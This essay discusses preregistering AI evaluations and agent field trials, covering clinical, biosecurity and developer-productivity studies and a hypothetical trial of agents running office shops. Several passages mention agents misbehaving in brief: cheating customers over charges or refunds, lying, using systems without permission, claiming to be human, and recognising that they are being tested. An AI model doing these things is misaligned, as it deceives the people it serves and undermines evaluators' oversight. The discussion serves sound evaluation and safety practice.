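The second study began enrolling patients four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a non-profit global health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Three Penda staff members co-authored both papers, and two of them hold stock options in Penda.

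The team registered the trial with the Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry, and PATH also described it publicly before it began. PATH (2025) announced in March that the trial would recruit 9,000 patients and probably have results by the end of the year. PATH's protocol summary from the same month, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), stated that researchers would contact patients after three and 14 days to ask about their symptoms and any further care. The journal received the paper in December 2025, so most of the delay in publishing the results was due to the journal's review.

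The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinicians. Its primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same problem, needing unplanned emergency care, or coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant.

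The secondary results for clinicians' work were much better. The panel graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. There was no significant difference in the use of antibiotics and malaria drugs, the treatment of high blood pressure, or patients' satisfaction.

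Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have taken more than 30,000 patients by the usual formula. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

PATH considered expanding the trial to add a reduction in serious harm, such as deaths and hospital admissions, as another primary outcome. Two outside academics calculated that this could take over 100,000 patients, and the team decided against it. The paper discloses all this, and readers could not otherwise have known that the team had considered changing its main test partway through.

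Although the trial was registered, the paper's abstract makes a stronger safety claim than its discussion supports. The abstract concludes that AI assistance "was safe", but the discussion says that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and that similar rates of harm don't show the two kinds of care were equally safe.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw figures show slightly more treatment failures with AI Consult, and the adjusted figure suggests fewer. This can happen when the two groups attend different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

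| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

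Randomisation usually keeps such imbalances small, but the team randomised 103 clinicians rather than thousands of patients, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman regardless of who provided it, the raw comparison was biased against AI Consult. The adjustment also allowed for differences between clinicians, which stops one busy clinician with many failures from distorting the result.

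This is the likely explanation, but readers can't confirm it because the paper doesn't give failure rates for each clinic. A separate model estimated a benefit from AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with this explanation. But the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent of each other.

Anyone who could choose the analysis after seeing the results would have at least three options. The first row of this table is a simple calculation from the raw counts, and the other rows are from the paper.

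| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.08 | 0.81 to 1.43 | 0.60 |
| Adjusted for clinic and clinician | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | 0.13 |
| Also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.03 | 0.07 |

A company selling the tool could report that it cut the odds of failure by 28% and narrowly missed statistical significance, while a competitor could report that failures rose. Both would be using accurate figures from a well-run trial. A plan that names the statistical model in advance removes this choice. Agweyu and colleagues used the middle row as their main result, although the last row was more favorable to the tool. They also link to a protocol and analysis plan posted online in 2025, so readers can check the choice of model against them.

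Journalists can still miss the distinction. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that it was not statistically significant. The 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds of treatment failure, but the AI group had more failures. NPR disclosed that the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, supports NPR's global health reporting.

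### Comparing the two studies

OpenAI's study and the independent trial found similar results where they measured similar things. This weakens the case that OpenAI's study found a benefit because OpenAI paid for it, and that the benefit disappeared in an independent trial.

| | Study with OpenAI | Registered trial |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
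| Push for adoption | Coaching, rankings and praise | None |
| Quality of notes and treatment plans | Better with AI | Better with AI |
| Patients' health | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Median length of visit | 3.4 minutes longer with AI | 11 minutes in both groups |

The two studies differ most in which outcome came first. Doctors' ratings of notes are a reasonable measure, but a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. Treatment failure matters more to patients, but it is rare and depends on much besides the consultation. Neither study was large enough to detect a small improvement in patients' health.

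The push for adoption may also have mattered. Agweyu and colleagues deliberately tested the tool without extra incentives, the way many clinics would use it. Some clinicians in their comparison group had probably also used AI Consult in the first study. If they had learned from its warnings, the difference between the groups in the second study would have been smaller.

Registering the first study would have shown that Penda and OpenAI chose its outcomes, and decided to exclude the first month, before seeing the results. If they had registered the same outcomes, they could still have published the same headline, and errors in the notes would have been no better a measure of patients' health.

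In the second study, registration made it easy to see that the trial had missed its primary outcome. The team had highly significant results for notes and treatment plans, and a less scrupulous team without a public plan could have made one of those the primary outcome. The University of Birmingham's press release came close to doing this. Its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, leads with secondary results, and the line below it reports that patient outcomes did not differ significantly. The release also attributes lower spending on antibiotics to more cost-conscious prescribing. The paper labels the spending analysis as unplanned and treats cheaper prescribing as only one possible explanation. Readers can compare the press release with the registered plan, even though the plan does not bind the press office.

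### A registered trial of a possible danger

Registration can also help when a company might prefer a null result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. The participants worked with harmless materials in a laboratory set up for the experiment, so this was not a field trial of an agent. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, which might welcome evidence that their models add little danger.

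In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

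Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The difference was closest to significant for growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who stopped coming, who may have differed between the groups. It is also not significant after Holm's correction for the four individual tasks.

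The trial was much less informative than planned. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A company could not fairly cite this result as proof that its models gave no help.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which the paper labels as post hoc. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that people with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. These exploratory findings are useful, but without a registered primary outcome, the team could have led with them instead.

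The team registered the trial before the participants began, and registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before learning which participants were in which group. Between the two registrations, it replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. After the laboratory work had ended, it also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original threshold, because participants had received too little material to reach the original.

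The team changed its threshold for success after the work was finished, which would normally be alarming, but it did not know which group the change would help, and it disclosed both the old and new figures. A plan made this late is weaker than an early one, because the team could already see that success was rare overall. But it still prevented the team from picking a test or threshold to favour one group, which is the most damaging kind of choice.

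The team also preregistered a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. When the result goes in the expected direction, a one-sided test gives a smaller p-value than the usual two-sided test, so the team's p-value of 0.059 is not directly comparable with those from the Kenyan trial. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing the results for growing cells would have been a serious problem.

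Registration could not guarantee that the public would see the results. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the ten-member board. Such a board would probably approve a null result more readily than a large effect. If the board had refused, the registration would at least have shown that a trial had been run.

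### METR's unreliable estimates

METR, the AI evaluation organisation, shows that researchers can publish a disappointing study without registration requiring them to. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

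The programmers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. This stopped them from making AI look more productive by splitting the same work into more tasks. Preregistration works similarly for a whole study, because researchers commit to their measures and analysis before they see the results.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, when more programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

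The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who used several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

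Withholding tasks from a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 20% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true average saving is 32%. If the programmer withholds those two because they would be the most painful to do without AI, the study will find a saving of 20%, even if the other eight are perfectly randomised. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low. They apply to the tools of late 2025, so they are a poor guide to how much newer agents help.

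METR published its flawed estimates and released the data, though it had less to lose because it doesn't sell a coding agent. Meta said that Project Mercury, its study of people who gave up Facebook, was also flawed, but it didn't publish the results.

METR's post mentions no preregistration. METR declared the data unreliable after seeing the estimates, so a sceptic could ask whether it would have been as critical of results it found more convincing. A preregistered plan could have made METR's judgement easier to trust by setting a limit in advance, such as treating the estimate as unreliable if more than a fifth of programmers withheld tasks. But preregistration could not have made programmers willing to do half their work without AI.

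## Writing a preregistration for an agent field trial

A preregistration for an agent field trial can fit on a few pages. It is hard to make each entry specific enough for a stranger to check against the final report, because the agent will probably change before the trial ends.

Suppose a company has AI agents running eight office shops, all on version A of a model, and plans a 16-week trial to decide whether to move them to version B. Before the trial starts, the company should file a preregistration that covers the question, the agent, the setting, the primary outcome, safety events, human help, exclusions, sample size, the stopping rule, the analysis and the publication date.

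### A protocol for the whole trial

Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval to take a team through an AI evaluation in six phases, from the first idea to the final report.

| Phase | What the team does | In the shop trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose and what would count as success | Decides what gain would justify switching to version B |
| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses the methods and the analysis | Assigns versions to shops at random and compares profits |
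| 3. Project plan | Writes the plan and registers it (step 3.2) | Lodges the plan before week 1 |
| 4. Data collection | Runs any pilots, then the full evaluation | Runs the shops and keeps the logs |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis and checks it | Calculates the difference in profit |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and completes the record (step 6.4) | Publishes the report beside the plan |

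At step 3.2 the team puts its work from the first three phases in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. At step 6.4 it adds a final report that explains every deviation from the plan. Carro and colleagues consider these two steps the desirable minimum. They accept deviations that the team explains clearly, and they expect teams to go back and revise earlier choices.

This flexibility makes the protocol easier to adopt, but a company testing its own product should be stricter in some places. PREP-Eval puts pilots in phase 4, after registration, and lets the team adjust its plan in response. The shop company should finish its pilot before registering, or register again after the pilot. In phase 5, PREP-Eval also lets a team revise its analysis or exclusions after looking through the data. If the shop company does this, it should label the revised analysis as exploratory and publish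 it next to the original. PREP-Eval suggests leaving exact timelines out of the registration, but a field trial needs them because otherwise nobody can tell whether the company stopped early.

Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical study, and say it doesn't suit purely exploratory work or evaluations on very short timelines. None of the examples shows how the protocol works for a team that is following a plan while hoping for a particular result.

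Official guidance offers less. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, introduced a draft guide called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers language models and agents, but only in automated benchmarks. Some of its advice would still help in a shop. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft practice by practice, including its advice to define the objective first, qualify the claims and consider releasing transcripts. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions preregistration. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance that excludes evaluations of agents from its scope, although the network says many of the practices apply to them.

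### The question, the agent and the setting

The first entry should connect the question to a decision. "How well does version B run a shop?" can't have a disappointing answer. The company could instead ask whether version B earns more per week than version A, and commit to switching if it does. It should also state the smallest difference it cares about, which in this example is $50 a week because the company thinks a smaller gain wouldn't justify switching.

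Vaccaro recommends registering the agent's exact model identifier, the date of access, the full wording of the instructions, and settings such as the retry limit. The preregistration for a shop trial should also list the agent's tools, its spending limit, and what it can remember from one week to the next.

In Vaccaro's template, the team reports how many prompts and models it tried during development. Readers may not find this history anywhere else. Reuel and colleagues built their Evaluation Cards from published information and deliberately left pilot runs and mid-trial changes to preregistration systems.

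A company that rents its model from another firm may be unable to preregister the exact version. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) describe a preregistered test of a system that their own company, Aegix Insight, made for writing social media posts. The system used a DeepSeek model hosted by another firm, which gave no permanent version number. A company can check for hidden updates by giving the model the same 20 tasks every Monday and watching for a sudden change in its average score. The model should attempt each task several times, because an agent's results often differ between attempts under identical conditions, as Princeton University researchers point out. They ran each task five times.

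The entry on the setting should name the eight shops and state how the company picked them and how many offices declined to host one, because site selection could distort the results as it did for Opower. It should also specify who can buy from the shops and what customers know about the trial.

### Safety events and human help

Because an agent can raise its profit by cheating people, the registration needs a list of safety events and a method of searching for them. The list might include charging the wrong amount, lying about a refund, revealing a customer's personal details, and using a computer system without permission.

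The Princeton researchers used a similar method on a customer-service benchmark. An AI reviewer checked each transcript against a list of rules, quoted the evidence for any violation and rated its severity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the agents' accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

In the shop trial, an AI reviewer could check every transcript while people read a random 5%. The company should set the AI reviewer's version and instructions in advance, and hide from the human readers which version of the agent ran the shop. It could also test the search by planting 20 invented incidents in the transcripts. If the reviewers find 15 of them, they are probably missing about a quarter of similar real ones. The report should give the number of transcripts searched and incidents found for each agent version.

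Human reviewers also need a trial run. In the Aegix study, two people who rated outputs independently agreed no better than chance on how well the posts suited the task or the brand. A small test during the pilot could have revealed this.

The log of human help should give the time, shop, duration and reason for each entry. It should distinguish routine work, such as restocking, from approvals and rescues. In a rescue, a person prevents or reverses an action by the agent, so staff should record what the agent did or was about to do. Without that record, an agent that staff stopped from ordering 4,000 cans of soup would look the same as one that ordered 40.

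Staff who like version B might step in to help it sooner. The company can reduce this problem by not telling staff which version is running and by setting one rule for when to step in. For example, staff could step in only when the agent is about to lose more than $200, break the law or put someone in danger.

### How many shop-weeks

Suppose that weekly profit in these shops has a standard deviation of $100, so about two-thirds of weeks fall within $100 of the average. The number of shop-weeks needed for each version is roughly:

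16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one chosen. To detect a $50 difference, each version needs 16 × (100 ÷ 50)², or 64 shop-weeks. Eight shops can provide that for both versions in 16 weeks. Detecting a $25 difference would take four times as many shop-weeks.

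The company should assign the versions in pairs of weeks. At the start of each pair, a computer randomly picks four shops to run version B first and version A second, and the other four do the opposite. Each shop spends eight weeks with each version. Because four shops run each version every week, a holiday or heatwave affects both versions equally. Every Sunday, staff restore the same standard stock and cash, so that neither version inherits the other's mistakes. Each version can read only its own notes.

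This table shows what smaller trials could achieve if version B really earns $50 a week more. It assumes that the standard deviation is known and that weeks are independent.

| Trial | Shop-weeks per version | Margin of error | Chance of detecting the difference | Chance that version A earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop for 4 weeks | 2 | ±$196 | 8% | 31% |
| One shop for 16 weeks | 8 | ±$98 | 17% | 16% |
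| Four shops for 16 weeks | 32 | ±$49 | 52% | 2% |
| Eight shops for 16 weeks | 64 | ±$35 | 81% | 0.2% |

After a month in one shop, the worse version would be ahead almost a third of the time. A statistically significant result would overstate the difference, because the observed gap would have to be at least $196 to reach significance, nearly four times the true gap.

The same month could still reveal a lot about failures. If the agent has 400 conversations with customers, a mistake it makes in one conversation in 100 has a 98% chance of appearing at least once. A mistake it makes once in 5,000 conversations would probably not appear. A single example proves that the agent can make a mistake, as in Project Vend, but ranking two versions requires a good estimate of both averages.

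A company with only one shop would need 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, to test each version for 64 weeks. Both models would be obsolete by then. The company would do better to register the trial as a search for failures and rule out any claim about which version is better.

Sixty-four shop-weeks from eight shops also give less information about shops in general than 64 from 64 different shops. If version B's true advantage varies between shops with a standard deviation of $50, the margin of error for an average shop grows from $35 to about $59. Using 16 shops for eight weeks would reduce the margin to about $46 without adding shop-weeks.

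The $100 standard deviation would probably come from the pilot, and a short pilot gives a poor estimate. If profit over eight pilot weeks has a standard deviation of $100, the true figure could plausibly be from $66 to $204. If it were $150, each version would need 144 shop-weeks. A careful company would repeat the calculation with a higher figure before setting the trial's length.

### Precise and vague wording

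The company could register these three entries, or write something much looser.

| Entry | Precise version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | "The average difference in weekly profit, version B minus version A, over 64 pairs of weeks. Profit means sales minus refunds, the cost of goods sold or given away, half the cost of leftover stock, payment and model fees, and staff time spent helping the agent, at $30 an hour." | "The shops' commercial performance." |
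| Stopping rule | "The trial ends after week 16, apart from replacement weeks. Nobody compares the versions' profits before then. The safety officer will end the trial early if an agent injures someone, breaks the law or loses more than $2,000 in a week, and the company will report that it stopped for safety." | "The trial will run until we have enough data." |
| Permitted deviation | "If a power cut, flood or building closure shuts a shop for two or more days in a week, we will leave that pair of weeks out of the main analysis and run a replacement pair after week 16. Someone who has not seen the profits will decide. We will also report the result with the original pair included." | "We may exclude unusual weeks." |

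A vague primary outcome would let the company choose between revenue, number of sales, customer ratings and several kinds of profit after seeing all of them. Suppose version B brings in $60 more a week than version A before wages but needs two more hours of help. At $30 an hour, the two versions earn the same after wages, but a company that left out wages could report a $60 advantage for version B.

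The vague stopping rule lets the company check the results after every pair of weeks and stop when it likes them. If the versions were equally good and the company stopped the first time the p-value fell to 0.05 or lower, it would find a false difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%. The precise rule lets the company end the trial early for safety, but not present the early end as a commercial success.

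The vague deviation rule is the easiest to abuse, because nearly every week in a shop is unusual in some way. If the two versions were equally good and the company dropped the five pairs of weeks that were worst for version B, version B would appear to be ahead by an average of about $22 a week. The company could probably find a plausible excuse for dropping each pair, such as a conference, a broken fridge or a rude customer. The precise rule limits the excuses to events that the agent couldn't have caused, and leaves the decision to someone who doesn't know which version would benefit.

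The registration also needs a few ordinary exclusions, such as purchases by the people running the trial, who could buy more from the version they prefer.

### The analysis, the conclusions and the date

The analysis entry should name one main method, because two respectable methods can disagree. In the shop trial, the method could be the average of the 64 within-pair differences, with a 95% confidence interval. The Aegix study shows how methods can disagree. It compared, among other things, revising a post with and without the original brief. The confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.02 to 0.58 points on a five-point scale, which excludes zero, but the main significance test gave a p-value of 0.08. A team that was free to choose its method could have used the interval to claim success.

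Zhao and colleagues planned only four comparisons and corrected for testing all four. None was significant after the correction, and they reported this openly. But the plan did less to constrain how they described the results. Their results table labels two of the four "Positive; preliminary", and the abstract calls them encouraging. Human reviewers, who checked a quarter of the tasks, found an improvement in only one of those two.

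A company can prevent this by registering its conclusions too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the checklist that Reed's team used to grade three model reports. One criterion is whether a report states what evidence would have disproved its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. Advance registration is important because a company can easily invent a demanding test after its product has passed. The same criterion would work for a shop trial.

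The shop company could register these interpretations:

- If the whole confidence interval is above zero, it will conclude that version B earns more, and switch.
- If the whole interval is below $50, it will conclude that version B doesn't offer the improvement it wanted, and keep version A.
- If neither is true, it will call the result inconclusive and won't describe it as promising.

With a margin of error of $35, an observed advantage of $20 would give an interval from −$15 to $55, which is inconclusive. An observed advantage of $10 would give an interval from −$25 to $45, so the company would have to say that version B had fallen short. The registration should also set a safety limit, such as refusing to switch if version B deceives customers more often than version A, however much version B earns.

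STREAM also asks reports to disclose any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If the safety officer thinks the company should keep version A and the sales director disagrees, the report should give both views.

The last entry is the date when the company will publish its report, whatever the result, for example 12 weeks after the trial ends. If the trial stops early or never starts, the company should still publish the reason and any results it has by that date. The report should include every registered outcome, the log of human help and the log of changes. The company is more likely to meet the date if somebody outside it holds the registration and can ask what happened.

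### When the agent changes during the trial

A company can't always leave an agent alone for a 16-week trial. If the agent running the shop starts sending customers' payments to an account that doesn't exist, somebody has to fix it. The registration can allow repairs without letting the company keep adjusting the agent until it gets a good result.

The first rule is to separate the pilot from the test. The company can change anything during the pilot, but none of those weeks count towards the result. The Aegix team used 20 pilot tasks and 24 development tasks only to find problems. It then locked the 96 test tasks and calculated a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. A hash convinces outsiders only if the company publishes it before the test. Zhao and colleagues kept their hash and plan "for internal reproducibility".

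The team also limited the number of changes it could make to the system and recorded every failed attempt. Model fees for the whole experiment were under 30 yuan (about $4), so the company could have afforded to repeat it until something looked significant. Zhao and colleagues said that any improved version would need a new plan and new tasks, because the team had already seen the results on the old ones. Similarly, a shop company can't use the weeks in which it finds and fixes a fault to measure how well the repaired agent works.

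For the test phase, the shop company could adopt these rules:

- It may make up to three changes to the agents' instructions or tools.
- It records each change in a dated log before making it, with the old and new wording, the reason and the name of the person who approved it.
- It makes the change for both versions at once, at the start of the next pair of weeks.
- It can always make an urgent safety repair immediately. This counts as one of the three changes.
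- If it makes a fourth change, the test ends there, and any later weeks count as a new pilot.

The cap therefore limits how much the company can change the agent and still call the result a test of its original plan, but it never prevents a safety repair. Both versions run every week, so a repair that helps them equally doesn't affect the comparison. A company could still favour version B by repairing only the faults that version B tends to have, so the registration should set one threshold for repairs, such as any fault that costs more than $200. Readers can use the log to check whether the company applied the threshold to both versions.

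Replacing a model is more serious than rewording its instructions. If the provider withdraws version A after week 10, the company will have 40 complete pairs, with a margin of error of about $44 instead of $35. It should analyse those pairs and report why the trial was short. Version C needs its own registration. If the company used it to fill the remaining weeks, the combined results would describe a mixture of models that no customer could buy.

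Staff may also have to remove a failing agent in the middle of a week. If version B does so badly on Tuesday that they put version A in charge until Sunday, the main analysis should still count the whole week as version B's. Otherwise version B's worst weeks would disappear from its record, or even count in its favour. Medical researchers follow a similar rule, called intention to treat, and analyse patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stop taking the drug. The report can include a second analysis that counts each version only on the days it was actually in charge.

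### A place for surprises

No plan can list everything an agent might do. For example, an agent running an office shop claimed to be a person in a blazer. The registration should therefore reserve a section of the report for unplanned findings and commit the team to reporting, for each one, what happened, when, how someone noticed it, how many transcripts the team searched for similar events, and whether it had already happened in the pilot.

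The company can go further by setting aside a random half of the conversations before reviewers read any of them. Suppose reviewers reading the first half notice version B giving discounts to people who say they are journalists. They define the behaviour in writing, then count how often each version does it in the second half. This count is a fair test because they chose the definition without seeing those conversations. The method doesn't work for an event that happens only once. The company should report that as a single event, without estimating a rate.

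Safety searches still have to cover every conversation during the trial, so the people who handle incidents should not also be the reviewers who look for unplanned patterns. If an agent does something dangerous, the company should warn the people affected immediately, without waiting for the publication date. It can then add that behaviour to the list of safety events for its next trial.

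## Making registration work for company safety findings

A company can write an excellent plan for a field trial and then report nothing if the agent does badly. To prevent this, somebody outside the company has to know the plan exists and be able to act if no report appears. Five arrangements could make this possible.

| Arrangement | Who can see the plan | Who compares it with the report | What happens if the company publishes nothing |
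|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Everyone, from the start | Any reader who takes the trouble | Everyone can see that the report is overdue |
| Sealed registration | An outside body at first, then everyone | The outside body, then any reader | The outside body opens the plan on a set date |
| Plan lodged with an auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells the company's board, and the public only if its contract allows |
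| Review before results | A journal's reviewers or an expert panel | The same reviewers | The company loses a promised publication |
| Legal duty to report | The regulator, and the public if the law provides for it | The regulator | The regulator can seek a fine |

A public registry is the cheapest of these options, and even a bare entry makes it suspicious if the company never publishes results. But rivals could use the registry to learn which products are coming, and customers might behave differently if they knew what the company was measuring. In safety tests, an agent with web access could also find the plan and use it to recognise the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised tests without that help.

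With sealed registration, an outside body keeps the full plan and publishes a short notice that the trial exists. The Center for Open Science already offers something similar. Researchers can keep a plan in its registry private for up to four years, after which it becomes public automatically. The outside body must be able to open the plan without the company's permission, or a company with a bad result could leave it sealed.

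An auditor can also look at confidential records, for example to check that a shop trial didn't begin before the company filed its plan. But the company usually pays the auditor and decides how much of the findings to publish.

To extend registered reports to company trials, a journal or an expert panel would have to review each trial's plan and promise publication before anyone knew the results.

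A legal duty is the only arrangement that a company can't opt out of. It still needs a regulator willing to enforce it, as the many missing drug-trial results in the United States show.

### How a hash proves a date

A company can keep its plan private and still prove that the plan existed by a certain date by using a hash, the kind of short code that the Aegix team used to lock its test tasks. SHA-256, a common public formula for calculating hashes, turns any file into a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code, or to make a second file with the same code.

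Suppose a company calculates the hash of its trial plan and publishes the hash on 1 March, somewhere the company can't change it later, such as a newspaper. The hash reveals nothing about the trial. In September the company publishes the plan, and anyone can calculate its hash. If that hash matches the one from March, that exact plan existed on 1 March.

A rival could still guess the contents of a very standardised plan. If the plan is a form with five blanks and 20 likely answers for each, it has only 3.2 million likely versions, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in minutes. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

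The hash doesn't prove that the trial began after 1 March. A company could run a trial in February, pick the best outcome, write a plan around it and publish the hash in March. Readers need separate evidence of the start date, such as an announcement by the partner.

A hash also doesn't stop a company from registering many plans and revealing only one. Suppose a company is about to run five trials, each comparing an old agent with a new one. There are 32 possible combinations of winners, so it could write 32 plans, each predicting a different combination, and publish their hashes in scattered places. After the trials, it reveals the plan that predicted all five winners. That plan is authentic and its date is correct, but its perfect score is not evidence that the company could predict the results, because one of the 32 plans had to be right.

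A registry can prevent this by giving each trial one number, accepting one plan per number, and making every plan public on its scheduled date. The company can amend a plan, but each amendment is dated and stays attached to the original. Registry staff have to see at least the site and dates of each trial, or the company could enter the same trial 32 times under different names. Readers should also ignore any hash a company published outside the registry it said it would use.

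### What AI researchers have tried

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. *Reproducibility* describes them as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences. They didn't make preregistration the norm, and the low number of submissions suggests that few AI researchers will preregister when it is optional, even though academics can at least get a paper out of it. A company with a product to sell has less reason to volunteer.

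The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, planned ahead because it often had little time with a model before the developer released it. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, staff documented, reviewed and approved the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they started setting up the model for testing. The plan included the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the headline statements they expected to make.

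The plan left out the final prompts and settings because testers have to adjust these to each model to find out what it can do. This gives testers some influence over the results, since extra work on the prompts can raise a model's score. The institute limited this influence by writing guidelines for the adjustments in advance and using separate tasks for adjustment and testing.

Drafting the headline in advance is riskier, because staff who have written "the model gives little help with cyberattacks" may be slow to accept results that contradict it. A team could avoid this by drafting one headline for each possible result.

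The institute called its process preregistration, but its stated aims were mainly practical. It wanted everyone to agree on what the report would look like, to reduce the work during testing, and to leave time for quality checks. Its account doesn't mention publishing the plans, and outsiders can't check a report against a plan they can't see. The account is good evidence that preregistration can fit into a tight schedule. But it describes the institute's early work, so it isn't evidence of how the institute tests models today, and it doesn't show that companies would let outsiders check their plans.

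### Objections to registration

Companies usually have time to write a plan before testing AI, although they could object that testing moves too fast. The AI Security Institute planned even its quickest automated tests in advance, while aiming to finish them in a few days and report on them within two weeks. A shop trial that lasts for months leaves much more time. A company can also reuse most of a plan when it runs the same test on its next model. The exception is an emergency, when a repair can't wait for a plan.

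A company can preregister red-teaming, despite the objection that red-teaming looks for unknown failures, which nobody can specify in advance. The company can record which version it will test, which safeguards will be on, how many hours testers will spend, and what will count as a failure. Readers need these details to interpret the results. For example, three flaws found in 30 hours suggest a much more vulnerable agent than three found in 3,000 hours.

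How much detail a company can register depends on the kind of red-teaming. The institute sometimes had experts test whether a model would help with fixed steps towards a particular crime. A company could register those steps and how it would score them. At other times the experts pursued a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explored how far the model could get. In that kind of test, a company could register little more than the goal and the effort it planned. The reply therefore only partly succeeds. Readers would learn how hard the company looked, but testers would still have to decide whether some of the odd things they found were failures.

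Companies may also say that plans reveal trade secrets or dangerous information. Sealed registration addresses most of these concerns. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. When the plan is unsealed, the outside body can remove instructions that would help an attacker. Some results may still be too dangerous to publish in full, but the registry can report that the trial finished and that an outside body has seen the result.

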